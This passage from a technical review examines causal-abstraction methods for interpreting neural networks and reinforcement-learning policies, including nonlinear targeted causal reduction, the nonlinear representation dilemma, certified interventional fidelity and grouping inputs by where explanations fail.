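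The loss is computed from means and variances for each shift, so Kekić and colleagues drew 100,000 random sequences of pushes for each task and ran 100 episodes with each sequence. They made the pushes as strong as they could without significantly hurting performance. Weaker pushes would have had little visible effect, and much stronger ones would have changed the behaviour the researchers wanted to explain.

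Explaining the policy took 10 million episodes in total. In the simpler of the two tasks, that was about 2,000 times the roughly 5,000 episodes used to train it.

### Why curved maps need a penalty

Linear maps work poorly for many control tasks. Suppose a pendulum should stand upright, at angle $\theta=0$, and the reward is $-\theta^2$. If the pendulum leans left as often as right, the angle and the reward are uncorrelated, and no weight on $\theta$ helps predict the reward. *Nonlinear targeted causal reduction* therefore allows both the summary map and the intervention map to be nonlinear. The coarse model stays linear and Gaussian, $Y=\alpha Z+\beta+R_0$, so people can still understand it.

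The extra freedom is risky because the algorithm compares only means, variances and covariances. Take one candidate cause $X=U+i$ and a target $Y=X+W$, where $U$ and $W$ are independent standard normal variables. The right coarse cause is $X$. Now add a fast ripple:

$$Z=X+\sin(5X).$$

Under a shift $i$, the ripple's mean is $e^{-12.5}\sin(5i)$, which is at most four millionths. So the mean of $Z$ is still almost exactly $i$ and its variance is about 1.5 under every shift, which satisfies the cause term of the loss. But the ripple acts like measurement error in the mechanism. Without intervention, the slope of $Y$ on $Z$ falls to about 0.67, while the slope under shifts stays at 1. With the best slope and noise variance, the loss is 0.052 nats if the shifts have variance 10 and 0.004 nats if they have variance 0.1. An algorithm given weak shifts and limited data could easily select a cause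 like this.

The distribution of this $Z$ has several sharp peaks, so a check on its shape would expose it. Kekić and colleagues standardise the coarse cause to mean 0 and variance 1 and compare its cumulative distribution $\hat F$ with that of a standard normal variable, $\Phi$, at $m$ evenly spaced points between $-4$ and 4. They add the average gap to the loss as a penalty:

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big|\hat F(x_k)-\Phi(x_k)\big| .$$

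This approximates a Wasserstein distance up to a constant factor. The more natural penalty would be the part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the Gaussian formula omits, but that part depends on the entropy of $Z$, which is hard to estimate from samples.

They tested the penalty on random nonlinear models with three variables, using shifts of variance 10, 1 and 0.1. The penalty made little difference at variances 10 and 1. At 0.1, it brought the learned maps substantially closer to the correct ones, and without it the learned cause had several peaks.

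The penalty is a drawback when a policy's episodes fall into two distinct groups. The natural coarse cause then has a distribution with two peaks, and the penalty steers the algorithm away from it.

### When the nonlinear cause is unique

The uniqueness result for nonlinear models assumes that the noise is additive and independent between the two blocks, that the candidates' noise $U_\Omega$ has a density whose Fourier transform is never zero, and that the coarse cause has some effect on the target.

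The proof uses only means. Suppose two coarse causes are exact, and scale them so that both have the same slope. Both must give the right mean for the target under every shift, so the difference between them has the same mean under every shift. An added constant makes that mean zero. The states depend only on $U_\Omega+i$, so we can write the difference as a function $D(U_\Omega+i)$, and

$$\mathbb E\big[D(U_\Omega+i)\big]=0\qquad\text{for every } i .$$

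This is a moving average of $D$, weighted by the noise density. A Fourier transform splits $D$ into waves, and averaging multiplies each wave by the density's transform at that frequency. If none of these factors is zero, every wave in $D$ must be zero, so the two causes are the same.

If the noise is uniform between $-1$ and 1, some factors are zero. Adding $\sin(\pi X)$ to the cause then changes no mean under any shift, so the proof fails. Gaussian noise meets the condition, but its factor for a wave of frequency $\xi$ is $e^{-\xi^2/2}$, which is about four millionths for the ripple above. The theorem is correct, but telling the two causes apart by their means alone would take an enormous amount of data.

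In the linear case, the baseline and as many independent shifts as there are candidate causes are enough. The nonlinear proof requires every possible shift. Kekić and colleagues extend it to the loss they actually minimise, provided the shifts can take any value. They conjecture that infinitely many other causes fit if the shifts never reach some region. They have no guarantee for a finite list of shifts in the nonlinear case.

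The gap is bigger for control policies, because the theorem requires shifts on every candidate cause and the experimenter shifts only the actions. Pushing a pendulum affects later rewards through the pendulum's angle and speed, which nobody shifts directly. Kekić and colleagues had already shown that, in linear models, such unshifted mediators allow more than one exact cause. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the maps learned for a policy are the only ones that fit.

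### How special the exact models are

The existence result covers the class of nonlinear models described earlier, in which the target responds to the candidate causes only through $X_\Omega-f(X_\Omega)=U_\Omega+i$. The exact coarse cause is therefore a weighted sum of noise and shifts:

$$Z=c^\top B\,\big(X_\Omega-f(X_\Omega)\big)=c^\top B\,U_\Omega+c^\top B\,i .$$

In the four-variable chain, where $f$ is linear, the weights $c^\top B$ are the total effects 0.8, 1.6 and 2, and the formula gives back the linear solution:

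$$Z=0.8X_1+1.6\,(X_2-0.5X_1)+2\,(X_3-0.8X_2)=2X_3 .$$

As the earlier example with a squared term showed, a nonlinear link between candidate causes fits the class only if a direct effect on the target cancels the nonlinear part of the indirect effect. It is hard to think of a robot or a pendulum where this cancellation would occur.

In a linear Gaussian model, a push at a given time changes the target by the same amount whatever the state. But pushing a pendulum clockwise should help on one side of the top and hurt on the other. An exact match is impossible for the pendulum anyway, because its rewards are never positive, while a Gaussian target can take any value.

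Kekić and colleagues use the class to test the optimisation. They drew 10 random models with nine candidate causes and one target, in which small neural networks supplied the function $f$. For each model they used 10 million different shifts and 1,024 samples per shift. The loss fell almost to zero, and both learned maps converged to the formula. (Their printed measure of agreement scales the learned and true causes to length 1 and then divides the remaining error by $\sqrt n$. With 10,000 samples, even an unrelated cause would score only 0.01. This may be a misprint, but it makes the absolute values hard to interpret.)

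In this test, the learned maps for each model were neural networks with about 12 million parameters in total. Nobody could read an explanation from them, so explaining the policies required a different kind of function.

### Maps that people can read

For the policies, each variable at each time step makes its own contribution to the coarse cause:

$$\tau_1(X)=\sum_{j}\sum_{t}\sum_{k}w_{j,t,k}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(X_t^j-\mu_{j,k})^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right).$$

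Here $X_t^j$ is the value of variable $j$ at time $t$. Each exponential is a *Gaussian kernel*, which is close to 1 when the variable is near the centre $\mu_{j,k}$ and close to 0 when it is far away. The centres are evenly spaced over the variable's range, and the algorithm learns only the weights. The intervention map has the same form, with pushes in place of states and actions.

A heat map for each variable can show the result, with time on the horizontal axis and the variable's value on the vertical axis. A red patch might show that an angle near 1 radian at step 40 raises the coarse cause, and a blue patch that an angle near $-1$ lowers it. A linear map has one weight for each time step, so it can't give a middle value a higher or lower contribution than both extremes.

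The contributions can only be added together, so they cannot represent whether a pendulum is moving towards the top or away from it, which depends on the angle and the velocity together. The reader has to look at several maps and guess which patches belong to the same episodes, which is one reason to check every interpretation against the episodes themselves.

### Two pendulum policies

In the first task, a motor has to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policy must build up momentum by swinging it back and forth. The penalty at each step is $\theta^2$ plus smaller amounts for speed and torque. Kekić and colleagues perturbed the torque during the first 75 steps of each 200-step episode and used the total reward from the remaining 125 as the target. They did this for two trained policies, A and B.

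For policy A, the maps separated two kinds of episode. Rewards were higher when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise. The ten test episodes with the highest predicted rewards followed the first pattern, and the ten with the lowest followed the second.

The conference slides, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), report mean rewards of $-28.01$ for starts on the right and $-30.38$ for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. The gap is about 8% of the reward and more than 40 times its standard error. The pendulum is symmetric and the simulator randomizes the starting position, so the bias must come from the policy.

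This is the most convincing result in the paper, partly because the check doesn't depend on the coarse model. A plot of reward against starting angle would therefore have revealed the bias without the model, but the learned cause helped by suggesting where to look.

The linear method did not detect the bias. It gave mostly negative weights to the angle late in the observed period. Kekić and colleagues interpret these weights as showing that leaning away from upright lowers the reward. But a negative linear weight gives left and right leans opposite effects, so it can't penalize both.

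For policy B, the intervention map indicated that more negative torque would raise the reward, especially late in the period with pushes. In the recorded motion, the policy often fails to hold the pendulum at the top, and it tips over in the positive direction. The policy then applies positive torque to swing it through a full turn and back up. Negative torque at the top would stop it from tipping, which probably explains the map's result. The linear method led to the same recommendation here because the correction always goes in one direction.

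Watching the policy fail this way makes the advice plausible. A more direct check would be to add a small negative torque at the top in new episodes and measure whether the reward rises.

The size of the pushes is another reason for caution. Kekić and colleagues call them small in the slides, but the axes of the heat maps run from $-2$ to 2 for the torque and from about $-7.6$ to 7.5 for the pushes. The standard deviation must be about 1.5 for 7.5 million normal draws to reach that far, which is close to the largest torque the policy uses. The standard version of this simulator limits the torque to between $-2$ and 2. Unless the researchers removed that limit, a push of 2 has a large effect when the policy chose $-2$ and no effect when it chose 2. The intervention map depends only on the push, so it can represent only an average of these cases.

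### Robot table tennis

The second task is a simulation of a real robot arm with four joints and eight air-powered muscles. A ball gun fires balls at the arm, which has to return them to a target in the middle of the other side of the table. The policy sets the changes in muscle pressure. The reward, given at the end of the episode, is 1 if the ball lands exactly on the target and falls as the ball lands further away. If the arm misses the ball, the reward is minus the smallest distance between ball and racket.

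Two findings stand out in the learned maps. First, in episodes with high rewards, the joint that swings the arm moved it back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, while in episodes with low rewards the arm swung forward too early. Second, the robot did worse with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net.

To check the second finding, Kekić and colleagues plotted where 400 missed balls passed the racket. More passed above it than below, and more passed on the outer side than the inner. The maps for two other joints agreed, because holding the racket high and far out raised the coarse cause, and holding it low and near the base reduced it.

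The two findings differ in how well they support a causal reading. The ball gun sets the ball's path before the robot acts, so a relation between path and reward probably reflects how hard the ball is to return. But the policy times its swing in response to the ball, so a difficult ball could cause both an early swing and a poor return, even if swinging later would not have helped. The pushes change muscle pressures at random, so they could help show whether the timing of the swing affects the return, but the weights on joint positions don't show this by themselves.

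Padding the data creates another problem. The method needs episodes of equal length, so Kekić and colleagues filled the time after each episode with zeros, up to step 150. Episodes with a hit usually end between steps 90 and 100, and those with a miss between steps 125 and 135. At step 110, the data are therefore all zeros after a hit and usually not after a miss. Any weight on those later steps could reflect only whether the robot hit the ball. This affects the findings about the swing and the ball's path less, because they come from earlier in the episode.

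The linear method also found that the moments just before and during contact mattered most. But it gave each variable one weight per time step, so it could not show which ball or joint positions were good and which were bad.

### Policy and environment together

The effect of a push includes the policy's later corrections. Suppose the state follows $S_{t+1}=S_t+A_t+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the push, the policy is $A_t=-0.5S_t$, and the target is the sum of the states over a long episode. A unit push adds 1 to the next state, 0.5 to the one after, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2.

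A less stable environment, $S_{t+1}=1.2S_t+A_t+\delta_t$, with a policy that corrects more strongly, $A_t=-0.7S_t$, also reduces to $S_{t+1}=0.5S_t+\delta_t$. Every push therefore has the same effect on the target as in the first pair, although the policy and the environment are both different. If the first policy ran in the second environment, the total effect of a push would rise from 2 to about 3.3. The intervention weights therefore depend on the policy and its environment together, and a change in either can make them wrong.

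The coarse cause would also be the same for any two networks that choose the same actions in the same states, even if one computes the pendulum's energy and the other has memorised a table of good torques. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) places the method among those that work at the level of the environment or the policy and impose no causal structure on the concepts a network has learned. The paper's own method, CCW-Net, uses human labels for concepts to shape how those concepts affect the network's output.

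Other causal explanations of reinforcement learning start from a graph. *CausalXRL* (2026) reasons over causal graphs, and Madumal and colleagues' action influence models (2020) explain single actions but need someone to supply the graph first. Kekić and colleagues' method needs no graph of the detailed variables and describes behaviour over whole episodes. But it fixes the coarse graph in advance, as Massidda and colleagues note of the linear method, and it needs many interventions. The 10 million table tennis episodes took about 3,400 processor hours to simulate. On the physical robot, at five seconds a ball, they would take about 19 months of continuous play.

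## Does a good match show that a network works as described?

Distributed alignment search matched the equality network to a coarse algorithm with an accuracy of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues took this as evidence that the network checks whether each pair of symbols matches. But when Sutter, Minder and colleagues replaced the search's rotations with nonlinear maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), they reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models that couldn't do the task.

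### When the map supplies the answer

Distributed alignment search swaps coordinates of rotated activations. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible function $\phi$ in place of the rotation:

$$h_{\text{new}}=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}})\text{ with some coordinates taken from }\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big).$$

They prove that some $\phi$ then makes any algorithm match any network on every such swap, under five assumptions:

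- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as sentences and digital images do.
- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

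A small network shows how the proof works. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and its hidden units copy them, so $h=(a,b)$. The network returns true if $h_1+h_2>1.5$, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm first computes $V$, which is true if $a=b$, and then returns true if $V$ is true and $a=1$. The algorithm gives the same answers as the network, although nothing in the network computes $V$.

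We can force a match by numbering the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4 and letting $\phi$ send the hidden state of input $n$ to $(n,n)$, where the first coordinate stands for $V$. Swapping that coordinate from source 00 into base 10 gives $(1,3)$. No input produces this pair, so $\phi^{-1}$ may send it anywhere. The algorithm takes $V=\text{true}$ from the source and $a=1$ from the base and returns true, so we let $\phi^{-1}(1,3)=(5,5)$, which makes the network return true as well. The swaps produce 12 such pairs, and choosing a different suitable state for each gives a perfect score on all 16 swaps.

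A rotation can't do this. Swapping any one direction from 00 into 10 gives hidden units that add up to at most 1.21, so the network returns false. Swapping both directions copies the hidden units from 00, and the network again returns false.

The curved map is a lookup table. It identifies the base and the source, and stores activations that make the network return what the algorithm would. The general proof extends the table to infinitely many inputs, which is possible because a single real number can encode a whole input. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

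### Can training find such maps?

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps. On the equality task, rotations matched the two comparisons well in the first layer and poorly in the third, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With these curved maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the comparisons took place. Even in a network with random weights, the match was still more than 80% accurate.

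The algorithm that stores the first symbol stayed near chance with every kind of map. The curved map probably lacked the capacity to build the lookup table, since it fitted over 99% of the swaps when trained on 1,000 of them but no more than 55% when trained on 1,280,000.

The language models came from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ann". The coarse algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task in training, but curved maps gave a perfect match for untrained models of every size.

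The theorem doesn't cover these models because they can't do the task. They can still pass because $\phi^{-1}$ determines the activations after a swap. The model's own wrong answer appears only when the researcher makes no swap.

The most worrying experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether

$$(x_1=x_2\text{ and }x_3=x_4)\ \text{ or }\ (x_3=x_4\text{ and }x_5=x_6).$$

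One algorithm computes the two bracketed conditions and joins them with "or". A second checks $x_3=x_4$ only once and combines it with "$x_1=x_2$ or $x_5=x_6$". Sutter and colleagues trained a network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. In that layer, rotations gave the first algorithm a perfect score and the second about 0.75, while curved maps gave both almost perfect scores.

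Testing on new kinds of input helps somewhat. When the test sentences used names that weren't in the map's training data, the match disappeared for the untrained language model but stayed perfect for the trained one. But in the experiment with two algorithms, the wrong algorithm also passed on fresh inputs, so a map that generalises can still support a false description.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction can't explain a network without an assumption about how the network encodes information. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding. In other cases, a researcher has to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.

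### What linear maps assume

A linear swap depends only on which subspace the researcher exchanges. If a variable occupies 8 of 16 dimensions, $8\times(16-8)=64$ numbers determine the subspace. That is far too few to store a separate answer for each of 1,280,000 swaps, so a high score has to come mostly from regularities in the network. This argument is weaker for wide layers, because the number needed grows with the square of the width when the variable takes up half the dimensions. This fits Geiger and colleagues' finding that even random networks can score above chance if they are wide enough.

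A linear search assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Suppose two activations hold a length $r$ and an angle $\theta$ as $(r\cos\theta,\,r\sin\theta)$. The base has $r=1$ and $\theta=0$, which gives $(1,0)$, and the source has $r=2$ and $\theta=90°$, which gives $(0,2)$. Swapping only the length should give $(2,0)$, but no linear swap produces that state. A low score from a linear search could therefore mean that the network doesn't compute the variable, or that it stores the variable in a curved form. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix.

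Sutter and colleagues' largest Pythia model offers some support for linear maps. It began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of the linear match rose along with its performance. With the most flexible curved map, the match was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't justify the inference formally.

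In the linear Gaussian case, fixing the target and shifting the candidate causes in enough directions leaves only one possible coarse cause, up to scale. Kekić and colleagues also prove uniqueness for some nonlinear summary maps, so linearity isn't the whole explanation. A more important difference between targeted causal reduction and alignment search is when the interventions are chosen. In targeted causal reduction, the experimenter shifts the detailed variables and records the outcome before looking for a summary that predicts it, so the summary can't alter what a shift did to the target. In alignment search, $\phi$ also determines the activations that the network receives after a swap, so a search over flexible maps can find an intervention that gives the desired answer. Testing a learned map on interventions chosen beforehand would remove some of that freedom.

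### How many swaps are enough?

Even with the maps fixed, an accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the quantity that it estimates as

$$F=1-\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;i\sim\Pi}\big[Z(x,i)\big].$$

Here $Z$ measures the disagreement between the two models, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The researcher has to state both the input distribution $\mathcal D$ and the intervention distribution $\Pi$, because changing either one changes $F$. The consistency loss likewise depends on the distribution of shifts.

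For $n$ independent swaps, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that the estimate is within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true value. To be within 0.05 with 95% confidence, a researcher therefore needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times0.05^2}=\frac{3.689}{0.005}\approx738\text{ swaps}.$$

A margin of 0.01 requires 18,445 swaps. Picking the best of several explanations requires still more. Pîslar and colleagues' addition experiment compared seven coarse models at each of 12 layers, or 84 candidates in all. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among them raises the number of swaps needed per candidate from 738 to 1,624 for a margin of 0.05.

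These calculations assume that the researcher fixes $n$ in advance. Someone who checks the score after every swap and stops when it looks good has many chances to see a good score by luck. A *confidence sequence* corrects for this by giving an interval at every sample size, with probability at least $1-\delta$ that all of them contain the true value. Asiaee's simplest version allows an error probability of $\delta_n=6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ at sample size $n$, which adds up to $\delta$ over all $n$. The margin becomes $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_n)/(2n)}$.

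Suppose an explanation matches the network on every swap, and a researcher wants to certify that $F$ is at least 0.90, meaning that the whole interval lies at or above 0.90. This takes 185 swaps if the sample size is fixed, and 889 if the researcher checks after every swap.

A second version treats the test as a series of bets and needs only 64 rounds. To rule out a disagreement rate of 10%, the tester starts with one unit of money and bets on agreement. At the maximum stake, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05 and each disagreement by 0.55. If the rate were 10%, the game would be fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 5%. With no disagreements, the money passes 20 units after 62 rounds. Asiaee's procedure takes two more because its stake starts at zero. This version works best when the results vary little, as they do when an explanation is nearly always right.

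### Weak and strong swaps

Asiaee tested both versions on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The coarse models were smaller networks, made by reducing the second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 or fewer. Each test used two images, swapped each remaining unit with probability $p$, and made the corresponding swaps in the original network. The table gives the estimated fidelity with 256 units left.

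| How the units were reduced | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Removing those that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

All three reductions can be certified at 0.90 with weak swaps, but none can with strong ones. A claim that a smaller network preserves the original's causal behaviour is therefore incomplete without the swap rate. Neither rate is right for every purpose. With $p=0.5$, half the units take their values from one digit and half from another, which is a severe test of the mechanism but puts the network in states that real images may never produce.

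The swap rate also affects comparisons between methods. With 128 units left and $p=0.1$, merging scored 0.956 and removing the least variable units scored 0.917. At $p=0.5$, the scores were 0.483 and 0.493, but each had a margin of error of 0.046, so the difference is too small to rank the methods.

Whether the data support a difference can also depend on the type of interval. In a direct comparison with 256 units and $p=0.5$, merging disagreed with the original less often than random removal did, by an estimated 0.033. The Hoeffding interval, with a margin of 0.067, includes zero difference, but the betting interval, with a margin of 0.016, excludes it. A researcher should therefore choose the type of interval before seeing the results.

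The way of scoring disagreement also mattered, but only for strong swaps. For one reduced network at $p=0.5$, Asiaee measured a fidelity of 0.674 by counting wrong answers and 0.578 with a capped Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the intervals didn't overlap. The intervals overlapped at $p=0.2$ and below.

The second experiment tested circuits in GPT-2 Small on the same kind of sentence as the Pythia experiments. Each circuit was a set of attention heads, the components that move information between words. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the heads' activations from the original prompt, and measured

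$$\text{recovery}=\frac{g_{\text{restored}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{original}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here $g$ is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

A circuit of 3 heads recovered 0.964 of the preference, and one of 13 heads recovered 0.972. After 2,000 prompts, the margins of error were about 0.070 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.005 with betting. Even the betting intervals overlap slightly, so they don't establish that the ten extra heads help. Testing both circuits on the same prompts and analysing the differences would be more sensitive. Betting can certify both circuits at 0.95, after 840 prompts for the small one and 357 for the large one.

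These intervals measure only how precisely a researcher knows the score. Asiaee acknowledges that they can't show whether the score captures the right mechanism. The perfect match with untrained Pythia models would pass easily if the test prompts used the same names as the training prompts, but it would fail with new names, because new names change $\mathcal D$.

Asiaee's method also lets a researcher search for failures by drawing some interventions from $\Pi$ and others from wherever failures seem likely, then reweighting the results so that they still estimate the original $F$. In the experiments, this offered little advantage. To show that a poor explanation fell below 0.70, the best targeted search needed a median of 118 samples, compared with 88 for random sampling. To certify a good explanation, the same search needed 3,800 samples instead of 1,217.

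### Finding where an explanation fails

A precise average can still hide a pattern in the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such a pattern in four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find the activations that best match the proposed variable, for example with distributed alignment search.
3. Test swaps between every pair of inputs and link two inputs if the swap works in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have links.
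4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

Pîslar and colleagues also grouped inputs by which swaps succeed. The classifier adds a test of whether the groups reflect something about the inputs.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on a logic task. The correct answer is "$C$ or $E$", where $C$ is true when two pairs of symbols both differ and $E$ is true when the symbols in another pair match. They then looked for activations that hold the final answer and found a location in the network with an accuracy of about 0.78.

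We can nearly reproduce this figure by assuming that the activations hold only $E$. After a swap, the network then returns "$C$ from the base or $E$ from the source", while the coarse model takes both from the source. The two disagree only if the source's $E$ is false and the inputs differ in $C$. If $E$ is true half the time and $C$ a quarter of the time, independently, the probability of disagreement is

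$$\frac12\times\left(2\times\frac14\times\frac34\right)=\frac{3}{16},$$

which gives an accuracy of 0.81.

As this calculation suggests, the method split the inputs into one group where $C$ was false and another where it was true. Swaps worked well within each group but poorly between them, so $C$ needed to be a separate variable. Repeating the procedure on $C$ revealed one of its two conditions. Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes "($A$ and $B$) or $E$", where $A$ and $B$ are the two conditions in $C$, and not the equivalent "($A$ or $E$) and ($B$ or $E$)". Searching the network directly for "$A$ or $E$" would be a useful check on this.

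Their second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google language model. The prompt lists ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled the cup. They hypothesized that the model finds the position of the right statement and looks up the name there. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis failed for questions about the middle statements. Earlier research had found the same pattern by hand.

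A classifier that used only the statement's position picked out inputs on which 90% of swaps succeeded. One that used features extracted from the model's activations reached 98%. The hypothesis is therefore close to correct for a group of inputs identifiable in advance, but that group contains only about 40% of the questions if they are spread evenly over the ten positions.

Testing all pairs of prompts provides less evidence than the same number of independent swaps would, because each prompt appears in many pairs. Li and colleagues used 512 prompts, which gives 261,632 ordered pairs. Hoeffding's inequality for averages over pairs gives the same guarantee as 256 independent swaps, a margin of about 0.085 for the overall accuracy.

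The third test is less convincing. Li and colleagues looked for activations in Llama-3.1-8B that hold the language spoken in a city, separately from its country, continent and other attributes. The overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but the method found a group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an accuracy of about 98%. Swapping the language of two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so activations that had nothing to do with language would also score well within that group. The 98% therefore doesn't show that the match holds within a group, although the grouping does show that it fails between languages. High scores in the logic and statement tasks are stronger evidence of a match, because many swaps within a group there should change the answer.

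Someone still has to propose a task and a hypothesis before the method can be used. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and they expect large, well-explained groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### What to report with a match

Under Asiaee's checklist, researchers should state the inputs, the interventions, the score and a confidence sequence, and correct for choosing among many candidates. The checklist needs a few additions to address the problems with flexible maps and uneven failures.

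| Part of the claim | What to state |
|---|---|
| Maps | Whether they are linear, how many dimensions each variable may occupy, and what the same search scores on an untrained network |
| Interventions | What the researcher swaps, how much of it at once, and how often the swap should change the answer |
| Inputs | Where they come from, whether the map saw the same names or symbols in training, and which kinds of input fail |
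| Uncertainty | The interval, the number of independent swaps, how many candidates the researcher tried, and whether the researcher could stop early |

For the logic task, the bare figure of 0.78 would become a claim about one linear direction at one position in layer 7, for inputs that the network answers correctly. The claim would also include the finding that swaps work well between inputs with the same value of $C$ and poorly between inputs with different values, with a margin of error for each.
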